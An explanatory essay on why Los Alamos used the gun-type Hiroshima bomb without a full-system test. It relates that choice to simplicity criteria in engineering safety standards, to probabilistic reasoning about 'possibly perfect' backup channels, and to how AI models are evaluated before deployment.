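# Confidence from simple design in place of testing: the untested Hiroshima bomb and AI models released without full evaluation

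## The bomb that was used without a full test

On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb, code-named Little Boy, on the Japanese city of Hiroshima. The explosion destroyed most of the city and killed tens of thousands of people. Nobody had exploded a bomb of that design before. The scientists at Los Alamos, the secret laboratory in New Mexico that developed it, had tested its parts and worked through the physics, and judged that a full test was unnecessary.

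The decision to use the Hiroshima bomb without a full test is one of the best-known cases of people relying on their understanding of a design instead of testing the finished product. AI companies face a similar choice when they decide how much to test a new model before anyone uses it. The usual account of the 1945 decision, that the bomb was so simple nobody bothered to test it, leaves out too much of the reasoning to show whether that reasoning could help them.

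A full-system test runs the complete system as it will be used. A component test covers one part, or several parts together, but not the complete system. Los Alamos ran a great many component tests on Little Boy but no full-system test.

### Two designs

General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran its laboratory at Los Alamos. The laboratory produced two kinds of bomb. Little Boy, the simpler one, used uranium and worked like a gun, a mechanism ordnance engineers had long understood. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), a history of the first nuclear test, the gun method looked less complex and far more certain than the alternatives from an engineering standpoint. Los Alamos had also planned to build a plutonium gun but abandoned it in 1944.

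The other bomb, Fat Man, used plutonium and a method called implosion, in which high explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Implosion was intricate and new, and it came to dominate the laboratory's work. David Hawkins, who wrote the official Los Alamos history, attributed the laboratory's growth in its last wartime year mainly to the urgency and difficulty of implosion. Little Boy was largely the work of one group, which Hawkins called quiet and efficient.

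Only the implosion design got a full-scale test. Kenneth Bainbridge, the physicist in charge, dated the first preparations to March 1944 in his report, *Trinity*, named after the code word for the test. His team held a rehearsal on 7 May 1945 and exploded the device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July. In a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's blog post *At no time was there any idea of testing the gun-type bomb* (2025), Groves explained that he and Oppenheimer wanted to be certain that the complex theories behind implosion were correct and that the bomb's design, engineering, manufacture and assembly were sound. A bomb based on correct theory can still fail if it is badly assembled, and a trial of the whole device can catch either kind of fault.

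Groves and Oppenheimer had enough doubt about the device that they first considered exploding it inside a steel container, so that they could recover the plutonium if little or nothing happened. They dropped the idea before the test, though by Groves's account many of the scientists still predicted a blast as small as 250 tons of TNT. The actual yield was nearer 20,000 tons. *The Test* (1945), Groves's report to the Secretary of War, includes an account by his deputy, General Thomas Farrell, who was in the control shelter that morning. Farrell recalled that the scientists felt their figuring must be right, but that everyone still had "a strong measure of doubt".

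James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British scientists on the project, reported what the Trinity test had shown in a letter published by the National Security Archive (2025). The nuclear reaction worked and, as far as he could judge from a first analysis, worked exactly as predicted. The implosion method also worked, and the reaction was efficient enough to make a weapon of military significance. The implosion result had no bearing on Little Boy, which did not use that method, but the reaction result had some, because Little Boy also depended on a very fast chain reaction, although in uranium. So by August the Trinity test had provided a little indirect support for Little Boy. That support cannot have influenced Groves's decision to skip a test, which he had made months earlier.

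Trinity fell slightly short of a full-system test because the device sat on a tower instead of being dropped from an aircraft. But it answered the question that worried people. A week later, on 23 July, a cable from officials in Washington to the Secretary of War was already calling the plutonium bomb the "tested type" (reproduced in National Security Archive, 1945).

### The decision and the two reasons for it

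According to Atomic Archive's *Freezing Weapon Design*, Los Alamos froze the design of the uranium bomb in February 1945, and by then confidence was high enough that a test before combat seemed unnecessary. In the *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), dated 23 April, Groves wrote that the first gun bomb should be ready about 1 August "without previous full scale test (and we do not believe this will be necessary)". He gave no further argument for skipping the test, and added that a second gun bomb should be ready before the end of the year, with others to follow about every sixty days.

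Those two sentences contain two separate reasons for not testing, though Groves did not present them as such. The bomb's makers thought they would learn nothing new from a test. They also had only enough enriched uranium for one bomb, so a test would have used it up, and the next was months away. Los Alamos's short online history *Little Boy and Fat Man* gives both reasons, saying that success seemed certain enough to make a proof test unnecessary and that a test would have kept the bomb out of combat. *A Tale of Two Bomb Designs* (2023), also from Los Alamos, goes further and calls a full-scale test impossible, because one bomb would use all the purified uranium the project had collected.

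The makers had two reasons to skip a full test, their confidence in the design and their shortage of uranium, and either would have been enough. With complete confidence, they would have skipped the test even if they had uranium to spare. But they might well have skipped it if they were only fairly confident, because they were at war and had enough uranium for only one bomb. The lack of a test is therefore weaker evidence of their confidence than people tend to assume. People who cannot run a test may also find it easier to believe that they do not need one.

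Some evidence suggests that the confidence stood on its own feet. Groves claimed in the memoir that the idea of testing the gun bomb had never come up at any time. That is a recollection, and the shortage of uranium was there all along, so it does not settle much. The treatment of plutonium is more telling. Plutonium was precious as well, yet the April plan gave the first bomb's worth of it to a test and kept open the option of a second test. Scarcity did not stop the project from testing a design that it doubted. The comparison is not quite fair, though. Groves hoped to have a plutonium bomb to drop every ten days from late August, so a test would delay the use of plutonium by days and the use of uranium by months. (Whether a test is worth such a price is partly a matter of arithmetic, and depends on how likely failure is.)

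*Why wasn't Little Boy tested?* (2020), by Los Alamos historian Alan Carr, quotes Bainbridge's 1945 report on why the Trinity test was held. Bainbridge wrote that nobody was content to try the plutonium bomb for the first time over enemy territory. If it failed there, the surprise would be gone, and the enemy might recover a large amount of nuclear material. Both dangers also applied to the uranium bomb, since a dud over Hiroshima would have handed Japan practically the whole American stock of enriched uranium. So the harm from a failure cannot explain why only the plutonium bomb was tested. The planners must have thought that Little Boy was much less likely to fail, or that testing it would use far more resources, and as far as one can tell they thought both.

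The supply argument also changed over the summer. Implosion needed far less uranium per bomb than the gun method, and the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts on his blog, Restricted Data (2012), that Oppenheimer proposed abandoning Little Boy and using its uranium in several implosion bombs. Groves kept to the plan, but by the end of July he intended to use the gun design only once. He explained in a memorandum to the Army's Chief of Staff, *Bomb Production Schedule, July 30, 1945*, that later supplies of uranium would go into implosion bombs, the first of which he expected in September.

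The same memorandum gives one example of how Groves treated designs he had less experience with. He could have had slightly more bombs by the autumn if he had switched at once to a type that combined uranium and plutonium, but he wrote that he had not done so "because of the ever present possibilities of difficulties in new designs". Yet six days earlier, in the *Plan of Operations* (1945) that he drew up for the attacks on Japan, he had called a combined bomb thoroughly sound. Groves was generally reluctant to trust calculations, but he made an exception for the gun design.

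The physicist Ernest Lawrence wanted a full-scale test of Little Boy. He had invented the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating atomic particles, and his laboratory at Berkeley had developed one of the methods used to enrich the bomb's uranium. He did not prevail, because by early 1945 most of the people involved regarded the bomb as nearly a sure thing. After watching the Trinity test, Lawrence wrote that he had known the fundamentals were sound but was "amazed that the whole business went off so exactly as their calculations had predicted". This suggests that he had not taken the accuracy of the calculations for granted, though Trinity tested the other bomb, whose calculations were harder than Little Boy's.

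### What "never tested" leaves out

Carr writes that Los Alamos rigorously tested every component of Little Boy and left out only a full-scale nuclear explosion, so he reasonably objects to the common claim that the bomb was never tested. The official history supports him. The gun group tested the components at reduced scale and at full scale, then ran what Hawkins called an elaborate programme of field tests and drop tests. According to the Los Alamos National Laboratory, many of these trials used bombs that had most of their parts but no nuclear material. The National Park Service, in *Developing the Atomic Weapons*, credits the field tests with easing doubts about the design, which is a more modest claim than Carr's.

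Mechanical trials of this sort could show that the bomb would fall properly and that its machinery would work, but not what the uranium would do. To predict that, Los Alamos relied on measurement, calculation, and a series of laboratory experiments that ran from January to July 1945.

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms, which release more neutrons in a chain reaction. Nearly all the neutrons come out at the moment of splitting, but a small share comes out later. Scientists had already produced chain reactions in reactors, where the late neutrons keep the process slow enough to control. A bomb's explosion is over before the late neutrons arrive, so the physicists needed those experiments to find out whether a chain reaction could keep going on the immediate neutrons alone, and whether it would then behave over time as the theory predicted. *Experiments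 with the Dragon Machine* explains that they did not have enough enriched uranium for this until early 1945.

The experiments confirmed the theory. Carr reports the opinion of Dick Malenfant, a retired Los Alamos physicist, that they supplied the final verification that Little Boy would work as designed. But Los Alamos froze the design in February, when the series had barely begun, so at least some of the verification came after the makers had committed to the design. Their confidence rested first on theory and older measurements. That order of events was reasonable, but it means that nobody was waiting for the experimental results before deciding whether to hold a full-system test.

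Other checks went on almost until the end. Physicists compared their calculations with a model experiment that stood in for the whole bomb, which can expose mistakes that separate measurements of each quantity would miss. Shortly before the finished uranium parts left for Tinian, the Pacific island where the aircraft would take off, another group checked those parts against the predictions. The remaining gap in testing was narrow. Los Alamos had tested the machinery and the uranium separately but had never exploded them together. For that last step, the makers relied on the argument that the bomb had few parts, that each had passed its trials, and that they understood how the parts would act in combination.

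### How certain was "certain"?

Carr treats that argument as conclusive. He writes that the scientists knew the bomb would work and that it was "a mathematical certainty". Glen McDuff, a retired weapons scientist whom the laboratory quotes, calls the bomb "guaranteed to work". Both men were speaking more than seventy years after the bomb had worked, when it was easier to call success guaranteed. Hawkins, writing in 1946, was more careful. He claimed only that the gun bomb was "more certain of high-order operation, without having been tested" than the implosion design, which Los Alamos did test.

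The planners' own estimates show how unsure they were of the bomb's strength. In April Groves told Stimson that the gun bomb would explode with the force of 8,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT. In May a committee of officers and scientists met in Oppenheimer's office to discuss targets and the height at which each bomb should explode. The best height depends on the size of the explosion, which could not be predicted accurately, according to the minutes in Atomic Archive's *Summary of Target Committee Meetings* (1945). The members therefore asked for Little Boy fuzes to suit either 5,000 or 15,000 tons. Based on what they knew then, they would use the 5,000-ton setting, but they would keep the other ready in case they knew more by the time of delivery. On 24 July, two weeks before Hiroshima, Groves expected more than 10,000 tons and thought the figure could well be as much as 30,000.

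| Date | Little Boy (tons of TNT) | Plutonium bomb (tons of TNT) |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 1945, estimate by Groves | 8,000 to 20,000 | 4,000 to 6,000 |
| 10–11 May, fuze settings in Atomic Archive | 5,000 or 15,000 | 700, 2,000 or 5,000 |
| 24 July, estimate by Groves | over 10,000, possibly 30,000 | about 15,000 |
| August, as given in *Little Boy and Fat Man* | about 14,000 | 20,000 |

The top of the range for Little Boy was two and a half times the bottom in April and three times the bottom in July. Three months of further work had raised the estimate without narrowing it. In May the committee had three settings for the plutonium bomb, the highest about seven times the lowest, and noted that it would use the data from Trinity. By late July, after the Trinity test, Groves could give a single figure for that bomb, though it was still somewhat low. The committee had no such test to wait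 for with Little Boy.

Even a full-system test does not measure a bomb's strength exactly. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (2021) describes how scientists have revised their estimate of the Trinity explosion several times, between about 18,000 and 21,000 tons of TNT. It also reports that the original team put its uncertainty at roughly 20 per cent, which is much smaller than a factor of three.

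The planners had good grounds for being sure that the bomb would produce a large nuclear explosion, but they did not know how large, and they made their arrangements accordingly. Carr's phrase is a fair description of whether the bomb would explode, although it exaggerates somewhat, since no amount of mathematics rules out a badly made part. It is wrong about the strength of the explosion. The planners could accept that uncertainty because any result in the range would have devastated a large part of a city, which was their purpose.

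Hardly anyone had tried to predict the effects of the bomb's radiation. Wellerstein writes that nobody knew exactly how much radiation the Hiroshima bomb gave off, and that Oppenheimer and Groves had not thought much about radiation before they used it. This is a little too strong, because on 30 July Groves did pass on rough distances within which radiation might kill people in the open. But he had drawn them from Trinity, which tested a bomb of the other design, and he expected no damaging effects on the ground from radioactive material. Nobody had counted radiation as part of whether Little Boy worked, so no component test addressed it, and the makers' confidence, however well founded, did not extend to it.

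### The terms for AI models

The makers of Little Boy chose every part of it and could explain what each part was for. The AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude instead get their behaviour from training on data. Engineers choose a model's general structure, its data and the training procedure, which gradually adjusts an enormous quantity of numbers inside the model until its output scores well. No engineer picks those numbers individually, and no design drawing shows what the finished model will do with a given request.

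Developers learn what an AI model can do or tends to do by running structured tests called evaluations, which may take place before or after release. A set of hard chemistry problems measures what the model can do, while a staged situation in which a lie would help it finish its task measures what it tends to do. A model might do well on one and badly on the other. Evaluations also vary in how close they come to a full-system test. Asking a model isolated exam questions is further from a full-system test than observing it in a product where it has access to a user's files and email.

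A developer usually reports the results in a system card, a document that describes a model's evaluations and safeguards. In it, the developer describes its own product, much as Groves did in his memoranda to Stimson, although system cards are generally published and his memoranda were secret.

Deployment means putting a model into use, whether by the public or inside the developer's own company. Internal use is easy to overlook because there is no launch or announcement. But a company may use a new model to write software or help with research for some time before any customer sees it, and an evaluation completed on the day of public release comes too late for that work.

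## When simplicity counts as evidence

Los Alamos trusted the Hiroshima bomb without a full-system test largely because it was simple. Engineers who certify safety equipment call a device simple if people can check everything it might do. In ordinary speech the word may just mean familiar, small or cheap, and nobody can judge from those qualities whether a new device will work.

Familiarity is easy to mistake for simplicity. Ordnance engineers had long understood guns, but a long record of use is evidence only about the uses in the record, and nobody had used a gun mechanism to set off a nuclear explosion. Familiar things can also be very hard to check. Millions of people use a word processor every day, yet no one has tried every sequence of commands it accepts. Size and cost are also poor guides to simplicity. A chip the size of a fingernail can hold billions of transistors, and a cheap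 controller chip may run a program with more possible states than engineers could ever test. Little Boy was expensive, though it was simple in the engineers' sense.

### The argument and its five premises

The argument from simplicity is the claim that a system will work because engineers have checked its few parts and understand how they combine. It depends on five premises:

1. The engineers can state in full what the system must do.
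2. They have tested each part.
3. They know a law that predicts how the parts will act together.
4. The system's users will keep it within the conditions that the tests covered.
5. The engineers have measured the properties of the actual materials.

If the statement of required behaviour is incomplete, a system can pass every check and still do harm that nobody thought to check for. Without a law for how the parts combine, tests of the parts are evidence only about the parts. The premises about conditions and materials are needed to apply the argument to the object people will use, since a part that passes in a warm laboratory may fail in the cold, and a delivery of metal may differ from the sample the engineers measured.

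Little Boy had to meet only a few requirements, unusually few for a weapon: it had to fall properly and produce a large nuclear explosion near the chosen height. This list was complete enough to judge whether the bomb would explode, but it didn't include radiation, so it was too incomplete to judge what the bomb would do to people.

The component tests covered the machinery thoroughly. The law governing how the components worked together was the physics of the chain reaction. Physicists could use it to calculate from measured quantities whether an arrangement of uranium would sustain a reaction, and the laboratory experiments of 1945 agreed with it. They could predict the strength of the explosion much less accurately. People can know such a law well enough to make one prediction but not another.

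The premise about tested conditions was the weakest. The drop tests reproduced the fall, but the chain-reaction experiments had to stop far short of an explosion, and nobody had created the conditions inside an exploding bomb until Trinity, which used plutonium. The physicists relied on theory for the conditions they hadn't tested. This is legitimate when the theory is good, because a trusted law can support a conclusion beyond the range of the tests, but the conclusion then depends more heavily on the law.

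For the Hiroshima bomb, the premise about materials was well supported, because Los Alamos physicists measured the enriched uranium itself and checked the finished pieces. The plutonium gun shows why this has to be a separate premise. Los Alamos had planned that weapon around small early samples, but in 1944 plutonium from reactors turned out to emit many more neutrons spontaneously, and the laboratory gave up the design. The problem was that the reactor plutonium differed from the samples, not that anything had gone wrong with the mechanism or the theory of chain reactions.

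### How safety standards define a simple part

Regulators and standards committees have had to define simplicity, because a manufacturer saves a good deal of work if its part counts as simple. In aviation, the distinction between simple and complex parts comes from DO-254, a 2000 industry standard for aircraft electronics. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022) sets out the test for custom-made chips. A chip is simple only if engineers can use a "comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses" to ensure that it works correctly "under all foreseeable operating conditions with no anomalous behavior", and any other chip is complex. The European regulator, EASA, applies the same test in *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)*.

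Engineers decide whether a chip qualifies as simple by looking at how many functions and connections it has, how simple these are, and whether its sections work independently of one another. For digital designs, they also count the clocks and the state machines, which are the parts of a circuit that step through a fixed set of states. The manufacturer must document the classification and the reasons for it.

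The independence of the sections matters more than their number. Suppose a chip contains ten state machines with ten states each. If they never affect one another, engineers can check them separately and have only 100 states to examine. If any of them can affect any other, the engineers have to consider ten billion combinations. Even when every part has been tested, they still need a manageable way to work out how the parts behave together. This is why the FAA warns that "an item constructed entirely from simple items may itself be complex".

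A manufacturer still has to test a simple chip completely, though it mostly has less documentation to produce. The FAA expects the manufacturer to define the chip's functions, verify all of them, and check that the chip as built matches the design. Engineers must also show that the chip's timing holds up when temperature, power supply and the manufacturing process vary, which addresses much the same questions as the premises about conditions and materials. Simplicity makes a complete test possible in aviation, whereas in 1945 it was a reason to leave out the full test. The rules allow analysis instead of a physical test for features that engineers cannot reach from outside the chip, but the manufacturer has to justify each physical test it omits.

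The main standard in industrial plants is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It covers electrical and electronic systems that keep people safe, such as an automatic shutdown in a chemical works, and sorts their elements into two types. An element is a component or group of components that performs a safety function, typically a sensor or a programmable controller, according to the definition quoted in *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance* (2010), from the consultancy exida. Type A is the simple kind. Its failure modes must be "well defined", down to its individual components, according to Lundteigen and Rausand's *Extension to Chapter 2. Architectural Constraints*, and engineers must know how it behaves when it has a fault. There must also be dependable data to support the manufacturer's claimed failure rate, as *Unpacking IEC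 61508*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, explains. An element that misses any of these conditions is Type B.

Little Boy would have had difficulty meeting that last condition, since there could be no failure data for a bomb that nobody had exploded. The industrial criteria also class an element as Type A based on whether people know how it can fail, whereas aviation classes a chip as simple if people can establish that it works correctly.

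The classification affects which safety integrity level an element can serve. The standard has four levels, with level 4 for the most demanding uses. In a table from the equipment maker Schneider Electric, a Type A element with no backup can serve up to level 2 if between 60 and 90 per cent of its failures are safe. A Type B element with the same figures can serve only up to level 1, and needs a backup or a larger share of safe failures to reach level 2.

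According to Analog Devices, the committee did not rely on a low failure rate alone because predictions of reliability are notoriously poor and leave out design mistakes. Engineers can count random failures, such as a switch wearing out, but a design mistake is a systematic failure, present in every copy from the start. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft of the standard's next edition, states that the probability of systematic failures "cannot in general be quantified". A manufacturer that has met all the requirements may still claim the target failure rate, so a good process takes the place of a measurement.

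The boundary is somewhat vague. IEC 61508 has a second, looser category called low complexity, which drops the condition about failure data, and low-complexity systems are exempt from some of the requirements. The writer at Analog Devices notes that the 2010 text does not specify which ones, and has never found a satisfactory definition of low and high complexity. That edition is still current, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the likely date for the next. The draft of the next edition's general part, BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, keeps the exemption. It also divides AI software into three classes. It covers one class without additional requirements and another if developers meet additional requirements, but for the third it covers only the hardware that runs the software.

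### The possibly perfect channel at Sizewell B

British assessors could have used a probability for design mistakes in the early 1990s, when they had to judge the system that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a nuclear power station in Suffolk. The reactor has two protection systems, or channels, and either can shut it down. The primary channel runs on software, which grew to about 100,000 lines of code because it tests its own hardware and manages its own spare parts as well as monitoring the reactor. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of mistakes, so the assessors required only that the channel fail on no more than one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary channel is hard-wired, does much less and does not depend on software.

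Bev Littlewood, who studies software reliability, and John Rushby, who works on formal methods of checking it, later worked out how to combine claims about two such different channels. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) proposed that assessors treat the simple channel as possibly perfect. A perfect channel will never fail in a way that matters, however long it runs. A possibly perfect channel is simple enough that it may have no design faults, so an assessor can assign a probability to its having none. Littlewood and Rushby leave aside parts that wear out. They avoid the word "correct" because engineers judge correctness against a detailed specification, which may itself be wrong.

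A finished channel either has a fault or does not, so it may seem odd to give it a probability of imperfection. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) explain a similar probability with balls in an urn. Each ball is a version of the channel that an equally skilled team, using the same methods on the same problem, might have produced, and the black balls are the flawed versions. The real channel is one draw from the urn, and the probability of imperfection is the chance of drawing a black ball.

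With that in hand, the calculation takes a few steps. Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. Let p(A) be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p(B) the probability that B is imperfect. If A works, the reactor shuts down whatever B does. If B is perfect, the reactor shuts down whatever A does. So the system can fail only when A fails and B is also imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then make a deliberately pessimistic assumption, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Finally, the existence of a fault somewhere in B gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, once p(A) is known. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

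P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p(A) × p(B)

Suppose A fails on one demand in 1,000 (10⁻³) and there is one chance in 100 (10⁻²) that B is imperfect. Then both fail on at most one demand in 100,000 (10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵). For example, if 100 power stations each have their own version of B from the same development process, on average one of them has a flawed B. If the stations face 100,000 demands between them, about 1,000 of those fall on the station with the flawed B, and A fails on about one of them.

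At a single station, there is a 99 per cent chance that the simple channel has no design fault, in which case the pair will never fail because of one, and a 1 per cent chance that it has a fault, in which case the pair may be no better than channel A alone. The failure rate of one in 100,000 is an average over these two possibilities, because the assessor does not know which is true, so no station necessarily has that rate. The figure covers only failures to shut down. Needless shutdowns, which either channel can cause, require a separate calculation.

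Engineers cannot multiply two ordinary failure rates in this way. Suppose both channels are complex and each fails on one demand in 1,000. They would fail together on one in a million only if their failures were independent, and experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task have shown that independence cannot be assumed. Some demands are harder than others, so if one program fails on a demand, the next is more likely to fail on it too. If all the failures fall within the hardest 1 per cent of demands, each channel fails on one in ten of those. Even if the two are independent within that group, both fail on one hard demand in 100, or one demand in 10,000 overall, which is a hundred times the rate found by multiplying the two overall failure rates.

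In general, the probability that two complex channels both fail is the product of their failure rates plus a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are hard for both. An assessor who knows only the two rates does not know the covariance. The assessor does not need it when channel B is possibly perfect, because a perfect B never fails, however hard the demand, and the pessimistic assumption is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

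### When an assessor's beliefs are linked

The bound holds if the assessor knows both probabilities. In practice the assessor has only beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be correlated. Someone who sees A fail repeatedly in testing may wonder whether the developers understood the reactor at all, and so doubt B as well.

The effect can be large. An assessor might think there is one chance in ten that the developers misunderstood their task. If they did, A fails on one demand in 100 and B has one chance in ten of being imperfect. If they did not, both probabilities are practically zero. On average, A still fails on one demand in 1,000 and B still has one chance in 100 of being imperfect, just as before. But the chance that the system fails rises from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000, because the same misunderstanding makes both problems more likely.

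Littlewood and Rushby accept the objection and try to limit its effect. They argue that the only sound reason for linking the two beliefs is the possibility of a fault common to both channels, such as a shared sensor or a mistaken requirement. An assessor can assign a probability, C, to such a fault and assume that the system will certainly fail if the fault exists. The bound becomes C plus (1 − C) times the product of the two original numbers. They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, in keeping with the limit that British nuclear assessors recommend for claims about common causes. In the Sizewell-style example, the bound is then about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of which is the allowance for common faults.

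| Failure probability of A | Probability that B is imperfect | Product | Total with C = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | about 10⁻⁵ |

Improving the channels enough to make the product a thousand times smaller only halves the total. The total then depends almost entirely on C, which is a matter of judgement. Littlewood and Rushby think the true probability of a common fault could plausibly be as low as 10⁻⁷, but they chose the larger figure to also cover any remaining link between the beliefs.

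A system and its backup can share a fault. In February 2005 two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their feed tanks had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers shared the job of moving fuel, and the one that the system rated healthier could not get commands to the pumps. The aircraft's logic also suppressed a separate low-fuel warning unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to one mistaken idea about how to judge the health of the computers. Each piece of equipment may have met its own requirements, so more tests against those requirements would not necessarily have exposed the mistake.

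In another reply, Littlewood and Andrey Povyakalo in 2013 asked the assessor only for a separate belief about each number, with no statement about how the beliefs are linked. Their rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95 per cent sure that A fails on fewer than one demand in 10,000, and 90 per cent sure that B's probability of imperfection is below one in 10,000, can be at least 85 per cent sure that the pair fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The rule is rigorous however the beliefs are linked, but it leaves up to 15 per cent doubt, which is a lot for a reactor, and gives no information about that doubt.

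Both replies need an estimate of the probability that B is imperfect, and testing helps less with that estimate than one might hope. Zhao and colleagues report from their earlier work that, under the most pessimistic beliefs consistent with what an assessor has stated, even an infinite run of successful tests may not raise confidence that a program is perfect. A perfect program would pass a long run of tests, but a flawed program that fails extremely rarely probably would too.

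They get around this by requiring only that a channel be quasi-perfect, meaning that its failure probability is so small that it would probably never fail in its working life. A reactor might make two demands a year for 50 years, so a channel that fails on average once in 10,000 demands has about a 99 per cent chance of getting through all of them. For some numbers, this gives less pessimistic results than requiring perfection does, and the results respond better to testing. But the permitted failure probability adds a term to the two-channel bound. At one in 10,000, that term would be about ten times the product in the Sizewell-style example, so an assessor who wants to claim one failure in 100,000 demands has to set a much stricter standard for quasi-perfection.

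### A simple system on its own

A probability of perfection is useful even without a second channel. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses it to explain how regulators can reasonably certify aircraft software. A failure rate becomes less reassuring the longer people use a system. Software with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on each flight has only about a 37 per cent chance of completing 1,000 flights without a failure. But if there is a 99 per cent chance that the software has no fault, there is at least a 99 per cent chance that it will never fail, however many flights it makes. The paper offers this as a theory of what certifiers already do, and proposes asking them whether they recognise it.

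Assessors also use the software's record to protect against the possibility that it has a fault. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) calculates how much a record can support when the assessor has stated only part of a belief, namely how likely the failure probability is to lie in each of several ranges. Out of all the complete sets of beliefs that fit those statements, the method finds the one that gives the lowest chance of getting through a chosen number of future demands without failure. That worst-case chance rises as successful demands accumulate and falls with each failure. The paper develops the method for a single program, so it does not address how beliefs about two channels are linked. It also treats demands as independent, and related studies by Salako and a colleague found that even small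 departures from independence can change the answer significantly.

Little Boy had no track record and no second channel that could work if its design had a fault, so its makers could not multiply the chance of a fault by the chance that another channel would fail. From the simplicity of the design, they could have claimed at most that the chance of a failure through a design fault was no greater than the chance that the design had such a fault. Nobody seems to have estimated that chance in 1945. The closest modern figures come from Littlewood and Rushby, who consider values between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for a simple software channel after extensive checking. They add that nobody has experience in assessing such probabilities, and that they "really have little idea what values might be assessed in practice".

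## How a convincing design argument can be wrong

*Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* calls the odds that Little Boy would malfunction "astronomically small". The physics may well have implied odds like that, but the people who chose the theory, decided what to include in the model and did the arithmetic were more likely than that to have made a serious mistake.

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg pointed out in *Probing the Improbable* (2008) that every risk calculation relies on an argument that could be wrong. An expert who calculates a risk of one in a million has shown only that the risk is that low if the argument is sound. The expert cannot fully allow for the chance that it is wrong, because that would take a further argument, which could be wrong too.

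### The formula

Let X stand for the failure that worries people, and A for the argument being sound. P means "the probability of", and the vertical bar means "given that". Then:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose engineers calculate that a system has a one-in-a-million risk of failing disastrously. An outside assessor thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that their argument is flawed and that, if it is, the risk of disaster is 10 per cent. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.99 × 0.000001 to the overall risk, or just under one in a million. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.01 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The assessor should therefore put the overall risk at about one in a thousand, a thousand times the engineers' figure.

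Almost all of that total comes from the possibility of a flawed argument, so lowering the calculated figure barely changes it. If the engineers calculated one in a billion, the assessor's total would still be about one in a thousand. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports a talk by Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote a safety study for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva. He spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ that it would cause a black-hole disaster. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the actual risk depends almost entirely on how likely the argument is to be wrong. Even a proof that a disaster is impossible leaves some risk, because the proof may contain a mistake.

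The correction matters much less for modest claims. If engineers put the chance of failure at 5 per cent, and the assessor allows a 1 per cent chance that their argument is flawed and a 50 per cent chance of failure if it is, the total rises only to about 5.5 per cent. The makers of Little Boy were in roughly this position, since they needed good odds of one explosion, and ordinary doubts about their reasoning would not have changed those odds much. A claim that a catastrophe is extremely unlikely is harder to defend, because allowing for mistakes can hardly lower an estimate that is already close to zero and in practice raises it.

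An assessor who treats a simple design as possibly perfect in effect sets P(X|A), the probability of failure if the design argument is sound, to zero and P(X|not A), the probability of failure if the argument is flawed, to one. Ord and colleagues leave both values open, partly because a design can work even if the argument for it is flawed. Engineers can be right by luck, or for reasons they have misunderstood.

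### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide the possible mistakes into those in the theory, the model and the calculation. To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for example, astronomers start with a theory of gravity. They combine it with observations of the asteroid to build a model, deciding whether to include the other planets, and then calculate the asteroid's path. The theory and the model need only be adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many problems, but not for the electrons in an atom.

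Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. In the nineteenth century, he calculated from the Earth's temperature and the way rock conducts heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. Neither he nor anyone else knew that radioactive decay produces heat inside the Earth. A physicist who left out that heat today would be making a mistake in the model, because the theory is now available. Other failures come from ordinary mistakes in calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because software from its contractor, Lockheed Martin, used imperial units where NASA's software expected metric ones.

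An argument is sound only if it survives all three stages, so its chance of being sound is:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

If we are 99.9 per cent confident in an argument's theory and 99 per cent confident in each of its model and its calculations, there is still about a 2 per cent chance that the argument is flawed. This estimate treats calculation errors as independent of the other mistakes, which is only approximately true because a rushed team probably makes more mistakes of every kind.

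Most of the five premises behind the argument from simplicity concern the model, since engineers must know the requirements, materials and conditions of use to model the right thing. The law of how the parts combine belongs to the theory. None of the premises covers arithmetic or the interpretation of results, where mistakes can also make a good design look bad. Two days before the Trinity test, Los Alamos scientists set off a copy of the device without its plutonium, and the first results suggested that the implosion would be too weak. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, spent the next few hours checking the data more carefully and concluded that Trinity would probably work.

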